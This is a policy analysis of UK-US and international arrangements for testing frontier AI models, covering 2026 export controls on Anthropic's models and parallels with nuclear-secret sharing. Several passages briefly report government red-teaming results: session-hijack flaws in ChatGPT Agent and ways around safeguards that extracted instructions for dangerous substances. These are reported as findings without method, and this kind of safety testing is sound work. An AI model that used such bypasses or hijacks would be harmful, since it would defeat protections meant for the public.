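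These exercises gave the institutes better shared methods, which they need before they can trust one another's results. But all the models were already available to the public, so the exercises did not try out pre-deployment testing. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, is missing from the published lists of participants in the language and agent exercises. The network could carry on without American testers, at least for work on public models.

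In 2026 Britain tried to turn the methods into guidance, starting with the best practice it planned to publish at the network's July meeting. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Reuters that AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that April had made many other governments keen to learn from it. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AISI would also publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, a plan set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Other members can ignore such guidance, since the network has no procedure for making it compulsory.

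### The Council of Europe's binding treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Britain, the United States and the European Union signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

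Parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to all three, and must require testing before an AI system's first use "where appropriate". That comes close to a duty of pre-deployment testing, but each government can decide when testing is appropriate. The duty is also domestic, so a government that tested a model would not have to let an ally take part or see the full results, although the parties do promise to exchange useful information about AI's effects on rights and democracy.

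The treaty applies fully to public bodies and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The United States had reportedly pressed for a treaty limited to public bodies, and giving governments this choice was the compromise. An American government could argue that its voluntary agreements with developers count as appropriate measures.

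For frontier AI, the treaty's exclusions matter most. Parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence at all, and it covers research on systems not yet available for use only if the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company that ran a dangerous model inside its own laboratory for months could therefore be outside the treaty for most of that time. An exchange between allies about a model's ability to write cyberweapons would usually count as national security, so the treaty would not require it.

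Enforcement is light. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. If two governments disagree about the treaty, they must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, and neither can force the other into arbitration. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice, about half the 180 days' notice in the non-binding Technology Prosperity Deal.

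The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. Too few had ratified it by the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. Until it enters into force, signatories have only a general duty under international law not to defeat its purpose. American ratification looks unlikely under President Trump, whose administration has objected to foreign rules on American technology companies.

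The treaty is general because it was written for dozens of countries with different legal systems. It may still help people harmed by a government's bad use of AI in welfare or policing. But ratifying it would not give Britain access to any model or a right to any American test report.

### Political promises in Hiroshima and Paris

The leaders of the G7 rich democracies published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, after talks between governments that Japan had begun at the Hiroshima summit. The code has eleven points and leaves nearly all the work to companies. Under the code, developers should test their models, report serious incidents, protect model weights and publish what their models can and can't do, among other things.

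In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer the same questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers, which helps outsiders compare companies that describe their safety work in different ways. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But the companies choose what to disclose, and the OECD does not inspect their laboratories to check their answers. A developer that ignored the code or stopped reporting would face criticism at most.

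President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to go further on 9 November 2026, when he brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part.

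Britain was not among the signatories either. Burnham joined the meeting (10 Downing Street, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026) and offered AISI's expertise. Japan's prime minister also took part without signing. She argued that countries could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews (2026).

In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to build "a structured framework for cooperation". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that, under the commitments, governments, developers and researchers would agree on a common way to evaluate models for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of human control. They would build on the network's work and put results that are not sensitive in a public repository. They would also strengthen early warnings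 of serious incidents and consider a new international mechanism for doing so.

Developers promised to publish known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and have a way to shut the models down. Governments said they would clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and planned secure channels for whistleblowers.

This covers more of what allies want than the Technology Prosperity Deal does, and it involves the companies that have the models. But Libnanews noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it has no shared limits on risk. It is weaker in that respect than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, on which it claims to build. Each company that made those commitments in Seoul agreed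 to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

A suspected breach of the Seoul commitments has drawn public criticism but no government penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promises, and Google said it was keeping them. Consumer law might offer a way to enforce the commitments, because many countries bar companies from misleading the public about their products, but a prosecutor would have to show that a vague promise was false.

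Public promises give critics something to quote. The parliamentarians would have struggled to accuse Google of breaking a private one. A signatory of the Paris Call that refused all outside testing would face a similar complaint, which might matter to a company preparing to sell shares or win government contracts. This pressure is weaker on companies that did not sign, such as Google and Meta.

Burnham wants a broader agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would have four guardrails: people should stay in control of AI, developers should report risks and incidents openly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two main absentees from Paris, but getting them to agree would probably require weaker wording.

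### What independence from trade bought, and what it cost

Cooperation on AI safety was quick to arrange because it was kept out of trade deals. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum within five months of their governments announcing them, and produced a joint report on an unreleased model within thirteen months. Trade officials can spend longer than that agreeing the agenda for a digital chapter. France and Kenya could join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without involving their trade negotiators.

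It also protected the UK-US memorandum, which had no trade condition, from the suspension of the Technology Prosperity Deal in December 2025. British officials could still cite an agreement that was in force when they called their American colleagues.

Although the agreement was separate from trade, elections still affected the work. President Trump took office nine months after the signing, and by June 2025 both governments had renamed their institutes and changed their priorities.

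Some of the work survived the change of US president and the renaming of both institutes, which were still testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 OpenAI described how both institutes had tested its products that year. The US institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another attack, they let an intruder take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute had looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic published a similar account of its work with the two institutes.

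It is less certain that the two institutes were still working as one team. They jointly published their reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in Biden's last months in office. In accounts from 2025, the companies describe the two institutes working with the same developer, sometimes on different problems, but say little about what the institutes told each other. On this evidence, the relationship survived, but the "interoperable programme of work" the governments planned in 2024 probably did not survive in full.

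Because the memorandum was separate from any trade deal, Britain had less leverage to keep it going. Britain gave up no tariff concession to get it, so it had none to take back if the Americans lost interest. Britain could stop sending its own test results, but this would also hurt AISI, which wants American results in return. A small agreement between institutes also has few defenders. If a new commerce secretary had ended the memorandum in 2025, no exporter would have complained, and most voters would never have known.

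In AISI's case, that weakness did less damage than one might expect, because testing was cheap, both institutes found it useful, and neither the president nor the prime minister had much reason to stop it. It would do more damage to a promise that was expensive or embarrassing to keep, such as one to hand over a report that could harm a large American company.

### Promises without money or authority

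Governments promise staff exchanges more often than any other form of cooperation, and fund them least. Britain's arrangements with the United States, Canada and Australia all include them. Cost is not the main obstacle for Britain. If sending one tester abroad for a year cost £150,000, a rough guess that includes salary, housing and travel, sending ten would cost £1.5 million, or about 2.5% of AISI's annual budget. The same ten would take up roughly a fifth of CAISI's budget, which is about an eighth the size of AISI's.

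Model access depends on developers' consent, so more money would not help. This also limits Burnham's offer in November 2026 to open AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI can teach Australian or Norwegian officials how to test a model, but it can give them an unreleased one only if the developer agrees, and an American developer may also need to consider what the US government wants.

Incident reporting lacks legal authority at an earlier stage, when governments need information from companies. The Paris signatories promised better warnings, and Britain and Canada agreed to use secure channels for sensitive reports, but neither promise helps if companies have no legal duty to tell a government about an incident.

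Most of the promises that institutes kept were ones they could carry out with their own staff, computers and grants. They ran joint tests on public models, worked out why their results differed and paid for research. Ministers could help them keep more promises without a treaty by giving each agreement a small budget, a named official on each side and a yearly count of joint tests and exchanged staff. Joint work on unreleased models would require either a law that compels developers to allow it or contracts that expressly let the institutes share access and findings with named allies. Contracts would be much quicker to get, but a developer could refuse to sign them.

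## Access to American models as a permission that can be withdrawn

An allied government can test an unreleased American model only if the developer hands it over and the US government does not object. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its most advanced models, and in September it reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI. It reversed both decisions within weeks, but no known agreement required it to.

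### From a voluntary agreement to an export licence

AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Neither AISI nor the companies appear to have published the terms for testing, so outsiders can't tell whether a company must give notice, or a reason, before it stops providing models.

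CAISI depends on consent too. Its agreements of May 2026 cover testing before and after release, and evaluators from across the American government can take part. NIST's announcement does not mention foreign evaluators.

Even a developer willing to release a model may hold it back if American officials ask. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Such a request has no legal force, but companies have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the White House.

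If a request is not enough, the Commerce Department can use export controls to require a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad. Giving the technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". The department can impose the requirement on a single company, for particular items, by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without first writing a general regulation or consulting allies.

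### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to selected organisations. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody. The company described the order that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American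 official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

The reason for the order is less certain. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government does not appear to have published contrary evidence. The company was also in a legal battle with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Chatham House treats the restrictions as part of that dispute. Allies may therefore lose access to a model because of a dispute between Washington and an American company.

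The law firm Mayer Brown examined the legal basis for the controls in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. The Commerce Department imposed them through an is-informed letter, citing two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

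Mayer Brown found this use of the powers new in several ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. Although the regulation concerns particular countries, the letter required a licence for foreigners everywhere. If the department's reading is right, a British official in London who types a question into a model on an American server receives an export.

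An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, so the court may never decide whether it had. The department could then send a similar letter about the next model.

Britain reportedly asked for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a source who told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026) reproduces a report in which an American official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that any relaxation was likely to apply globally. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources. On the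 record, the minister in the Lords said only that Britain was in touch with the US government, and declined to discuss American export decisions.

### What became of the "trusted partners" scheme

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that delegates discussed an exemption for "trusted partners" with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, around the opening dinner. The partners could have been countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. A White House official said only that the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*.

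The leaders did not agree on a scheme. In their joint statement, they promised closer coordination on AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* pointed out that Washington would have decided who counted as trusted and could, on its own, have withdrawn that status.

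The phrase reappeared on 26 June in Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. But all the partners were American organisations, according to Chatham House. A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use the model, while British government testers could not.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (see also Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos to foreign partners. No G7 scheme seems to have followed, perhaps because there was no longer a ban that required exemptions. Foreign access to Mythos 5 returned slowly. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing it only in early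 September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### The September request and the October reversal

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a group of American organisations, but not to AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, explaining that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States. The letter appears in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

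It is less clear whose decision this was. British officials told the Financial Times that it was a sign of a protectionist shift among American technology companies. But on 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic appeared to have complied, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

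The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that Politico relied on two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Nobody published an order, a letter or a legal basis for the request, though a request doesn't require any of these.

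The American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Both can be true if American agencies had finished with Astra first. It is unclear how many models AISI missed, and Mythos 5.1 is the only confirmed case.

The length of the interruption is uncertain too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report on 11 October that Washington had changed its mind. But AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico's report came out, and the date of the request is not public.

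On 12 October Narayan, the British AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the companies named in the reported request, so this example does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, announced in December, are better evidence that OpenAI, at least, had done so.

Narayan said Britain had worked to "retain" its access, wording that let him avoid admitting a loss. He credited talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither government published a text.

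When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan warned about relying on someone else's technology. He added that he was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", according to NDTV Profit. An understanding based on conversations can end when the people who had them leave office or change their minds.

### Proposals to make access firmer

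At a closed lunch during the G7 summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on safe access to advanced models and on a chip trade that excluded China. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum with shared testing standards. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* attributes these details to unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC.

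A coalition would make access more secure only if its rules limited Washington's power to withdraw it. Members would have to agree on who qualifies, how much notice they get before a suspension, and whether testing institutes keep their access when ordinary users lose it. Without such rules, the United States could suspend a member's access as easily as it suspended that of foreign users in June. The three companies would gain from a coalition either way, because it would help keep their foreign markets open.

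*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) describes four possible institutions: domestic regulation of frontier AI, an international agency to monitor it, an agreement restricting exports of advanced chips, and an American-led public-private partnership with allies. The partnership would train frontier models jointly at highly secure sites. It would begin with a pilot project, attract more investment if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country.

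Allies in such a partnership would co-own a model, which would put them in a much stronger position than needing permission to use one. But if the weights stayed in the United States, the Commerce Department could still stop foreigners from using them, unless the founding agreement limited that power. Cost is another obstacle. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. In June 2026, ministers described Britain's whole sovereign AI programme as worth £1.6 billion, which is at most around 1% of that. Britain would be a very junior partner, and American companies that already train their own models would have little reason to join.

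A more modest reform would leave the power in Washington but set clearer rules for using it. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it did so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Mondaq suggests that the department could publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Britain would then at least know in advance which models it might lose, and could ask for an exception for testing institutes while officials were writing the rules.

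Some British peers wanted Parliament to act instead. One asked for AISI to have the power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain. That power would help against a reluctant company, but not against an American export order, because the developer would have to break one country's law to obey the other's. It would probably obey Washington and withdraw the model from Britain. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that Britain train its own model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model might be useful in public services, but testing it would reveal little about what American models can do.

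### The case for American discretion, and the allies' reply

The Trump administration's main argument is security. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can find them in American banks and power stations, and the official who spoke to Politico said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Each extra organisation with access also adds people who might leak what they learn. These are good reasons for a delay, though none of the officials quoted accused AISI of leaking anything. The developers' own security may be a bigger weakness. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, the level needed to stop criminal groups and insiders.

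Discretion also lets officials act quickly. The department could respond to a reported flaw in June without negotiating with a dozen governments, each of which might have asked for its own exemption. Control over access also gives Washington leverage. There is no public evidence that officials offered Britain models in return for concessions on tax or online safety, but they could not offer this if Britain already had a right to the models.

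The allies reply that cutting them off leaves Americans less safe. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for flaws in systems such as power and water networks, and the June order stopped that work. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the G7 lunch that European and American financial systems are interconnected, so a successful attack on a European bank could also hurt American banks. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis.

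President Macron warned that American AI companies would also suffer if Washington could switch off access overnight. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order undermined the administration's own plan to export American AI when other countries already wanted to depend on it less.

The case for admitting AISI is stronger than the case for foreign customers, because AISI looks for the weaknesses that worried the Commerce Department. A peer told the Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister did not dispute this. If the peer was right, American officials had much to gain from reading AISI's results.

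Much of the disagreement could be about timing. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before release. If American agencies use the whole period, their allies can't test the models before release. Washington could instead keep the first 20 days for itself and promise the last 10 to allied institutes, while reserving the right to suspend the promise if it gave a reason. That would protect American systems first and still leave AISI some time, although ten days is short for a difficult evaluation.

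### What Britain could have invoked

None of the published agreements between Britain and the United States gave Britain a right to test an American model.

| Agreement or arrangement | Could Britain demand a model under it? |
|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum on AI safety | No. It states intentions and leaves developers' contracts in control. |
| Technology Prosperity Deal | No. It creates no legal obligations. |
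| AISI's agreements with developers | Apparently not, since they are voluntary. |
| World Trade Organization agreements | No. They contain no duty to supply models for testing, and have exceptions for security. |
| Exemption from arms-export licences under AUKUS, the defence pact with Australia | No. It covers arms that the State Department licenses, and the June order came from the Commerce Department. |

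British ministers did not publicly claim such a right in June or in the autumn. Narayan spoke of a long-standing relationship built on trust. The customer that sued over the June order was in a stronger legal position, because it could argue that the Commerce Department had broken an American statute.

Under a binding right, Washington could still have denied access by citing national security or simply refusing, but it would have had to do so openly and give Britain a reason. That might have mattered most in September, when a White House office could apparently interrupt AISI's work with a private request to two companies.

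## How Britain and America shared nuclear secrets, lost the arrangement and rebuilt it

Since 1943 Britain and the United States have used several kinds of agreement to share what they know about nuclear weapons. The first were secret promises between leaders, and most of the sharing stopped within a year of the end of the Second World War. The agreement they signed in 1958 is still in force. Under it, scientists exchange some of the most dangerous information either government holds, so its history suggests what an agreement on dangerous AI capabilities might need.

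### Secret promises at Quebec and Hyde Park

British scientists did important early work on an atomic bomb, but by 1943 the money and the factories were mostly American. The *Quebec Agreement* of 19 August that year (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1943) committed the two countries to pool their efforts on "Tube Alloys", the code name for the project. They promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give information to third parties without each other's consent.

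How much the two sides could exchange depended on the subject. Members of a new Combined Policy Committee (three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian) and their immediate technical advisers could tell one another everything. Scientists working on the same problem were to exchange information fully. But the two sides could share information about designing, building and running large plants only under separate arrangements approved by the committee. Britain would need this knowledge to make bombs by itself after the war.

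The main clause on peacetime let the president decide what industrial and commercial benefits Britain would receive. In September 1944 the two leaders went further at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They recorded in an aide-mémoire, a short note of their conversation, that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Under this wording, the United States could not leave without British consent.

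Roosevelt died the following April, and the American officials responsible for atomic policy had no authenticated copy of the note. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill replied in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* with a photograph of the note, which a trusted officer had flown out to him.

Congress knew even less. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, a draft of his remarks to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Lovett (1948) noted that the committee's members now knew the American position on cooperation, "as was not formerly the case". A British MP recalled in 1951 that he had disclosed some details of the Quebec Agreement in October 1945 (Hansard, 1951), but the British government did not publish the text as an official paper until 1954 (UK Parliament, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration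 between the authorities of the United States*, 1943).

### Why the promises did not prevent the break

The sharing had stalled before the American law of August 1946, to which historians often date the break. In November 1945 President Truman, Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, and Mackenzie King of Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history by Arneson, describes how the two sides then argued over what those words meant.

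Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. American officials hesitated to help build them in a country so exposed in any future war. They also said any new arrangement might have to go on the United Nations' public register of treaties, which could upset talks there on international control of atomic energy. Negotiations in the Combined Policy Committee broke down in April 1946. Truman told Attlee that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science.

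Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August. Its restrictions made no exception for Britain. Under the act, the United States would share information on industrial uses of atomic energy only once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive ones. A new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and nearly all the plants that made it. Exporting the material became a crime, and anyone who disclosed secret atomic data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

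The wartime promises gave Britain no defence against this. At best they were executive agreements that a president had made alone, and a later act of Congress overrides such agreements without having to end them. Britain could have accused the United States of breaking its word, but only by revealing an agreement that both governments were still keeping secret.

It is unclear whether Congress would have acted differently if it had known about the Quebec Agreement. Churchill told the Commons in 1954 that Brien McMahon, the senator behind the Act, had said there would have been no such law if he had seen the agreement. McMahon said this years afterwards to a visiting prime minister, so it may have been partly a courtesy. While his committee was still at work, TIME's *THE CONGRESS* reported that the committee's senators agreed on one point, that the United States should keep the secret. When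 the Joint Committee learned of the agreement in 1947, leading members were angry that Britain had a say over the use of American bombs. Telling Congress earlier might only have started that quarrel sooner, but it would have let Britain's supporters argue for an exception while senators were writing the law.

### What Britain got for its uranium

Cooperation continued on raw materials, where the United States still needed Britain. In July 1946 the two countries agreed to split new uranium ore equally. Britain soon had far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. Attlee complained that Washington was happy to cooperate on ore but much less willing where Britain would benefit.

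The United States reopened negotiations in late 1947, mainly to get uranium ore. British negotiators had orders not to ship any of their stockpile, but they gave way. In January 1948 the three governments recorded the result in the committee's minutes and called it a *modus vivendi*, an informal interim arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. The United States would get all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and could draw on much of Britain's stockpile of about 3,200 tons. Britain also gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return, it received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed.

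Lovett described the exchange of information as "heavily loaded in our favor". He was presenting the deal to legislators who wanted to hear that, but Arneson also notes that the United States shared less than Britain would have liked. Britain had exchanged ore, which it could hand over only once, for a flow of information that Washington could restrict at any time. An ally that offered test results or market access in return for a promise of AI models would run a similar risk, and should ask to receive the models at the same pace as it delivers its side of the deal.

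Britain and America discussed much closer cooperation in 1949. In early 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos as part of the British team and had passed secrets about it to the Soviet Union. *Atomic Shield*, the official American history by Hewlett and Duncan, lists the end of the talks under "Fuchs and failure".

### How Congress reopened the exchange

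Congress loosened the law in three steps and allowed the sharing of weapon design only in the last. In *Public Law 235* (1951), it allowed the commission to share data on refining ore, developing reactors and producing fissionable material. All five commissioners had to agree that sharing the data would substantially promote American security. The president had to make his own written finding, and the Joint Committee had to receive 30 days' notice.

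The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the United States give allies the information they needed to plan and train for nuclear war, such as the size and effects of its weapons. Britain signed an agreement under the Act in June 1955, but still could not learn how American weapons worked inside.

Congress removed that barrier in *Public Law 85-479* (1958). The law allowed the transfer of nuclear material for weapons to an ally that had already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and set a similar condition for sharing design information. The president also had to determine that the cooperation would help American defence without creating an unreasonable risk. Britain met the progress requirement because it had exploded an atomic bomb in 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957 without American designs.

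The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 also helped, because it made pooling Western science look urgent. President Eisenhower already thought the 1946 Act had been a mistake. Nuclear scientists and officials in both countries who favoured cooperation worked out what the two could usefully exchange.

Eisenhower signed the new law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Roosevelt, by contrast, had made his 1943 promise without telling Congress.

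### How the Mutual Defence Agreement works

Under US law, the agreement is an executive agreement that Congress authorised by statute. *Policy of Commission*, a section of the current US Code, still bars the exchange of restricted nuclear data with other nations except under the section that authorises such agreements.

Under Article I of the original *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959), each government "will" exchange information and transfer materials. This applies while both belong to a mutual defence arrangement, in practice NATO, and contribute substantially to it. But the sending government must first determine that doing so will promote its security and will not be an unreasonable risk. Either side can therefore hold back an item without breaking the agreement.

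Under Article II, the two governments jointly decide what information is necessary for defence plans, training, assessing enemies, designing delivery systems and developing military reactors. For other secrets about weapons, the government that holds them decides whether the other government needs them to improve its own designs.

Article III originally let Britain buy one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with fuel for ten years. In 1959 the governments added Article III bis, which covers nuclear materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. The United States sent Britain 955 such parts between 2020 and 2023, according to Salisbury CND's *Nuclear Information Service* (2024), which summarises research by a disarmament group. Neither country may transfer a complete nuclear weapon under the agreement.

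Other articles protect what the two countries exchange. The sender can specify who may see it, and the recipient must keep its security standards at least as strict as they were in 1958. Neither government may pass the other's information to a third country unless the other authorises it or has already given that country the same information.

Scientists do much of the work in joint working groups, whose subjects have included computer codes for weapon design, manufacturing and responses to warhead accidents. Hansard's *Joint Working Groups* lists 226 meetings in 1998 and 181 in 2001, or roughly four a week, about two thirds of them in the United States. Staff from the three main American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, attended a meeting at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in October 2000.

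### What the 2024 amendment changed

Article III bis used to have an expiry date, so the governments had to renew it, most recently every ten years. Their 2014 amendment, which took effect that December (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom*, 2015), would have let the provisions expire at the end of 2024.

The next amendment deleted the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout the article. It also made cooperation on naval propulsion reciprocal, so British technology can now go to the United States on the same terms. The two governments signed the amendment on 25 July 2024, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024). East Carolina University's library record, *Agreement between the United States of America and the United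 Kingdom*, lists the signing date as 24 July and the date of entry into force as 14 November.

In the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, British ministers said the amendment made the whole agreement "enduring". It is enduring in that no part now expires automatically, but the amendment kept the 1958 paragraph on termination. Under that paragraph, the whole agreement ends only if both governments agree, but either can end Article II, which covers information, by giving a year's notice before the end of a five-year term. Counting from August 1958, the next term ends in August 2028, so notice would be due by August 2027.

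The governments also agreed to settle disagreements by consultation, without a court or arbitrator. If the agreement ends, each must continue to protect what it has already received. An AI agreement could easily copy this rule on continued protection, which would address the worry that a partner might leave and publish what it had learned.

### Why the agreement has lasted

Five common explanations for the agreement's survival are its basis in American law, the technical gain to both sides, the ties between their staff, the lack of publicity and Britain's dependence on America. A factor that was just as strong before the break in 1946 cannot explain that survival by itself.

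| Factor | Before the 1946 break | Since 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority in American law | None | A statute, passed before the agreement |
| Technical gain for the United States | Large during the war, then mainly uranium | Useful but rarely essential |
| Ties between staff | British scientists at Los Alamos | Joint working groups |
| Publicity | Secret even from Congress | Public text, secret content |
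| British dependence | High | High |

Britain has never wanted to leave the arrangement because it depends on American help. The Ministry of Defence says cooperation lets Britain keep nuclear weapons at a much lower cost. But Britain also needed that help in 1946 and did not get it.

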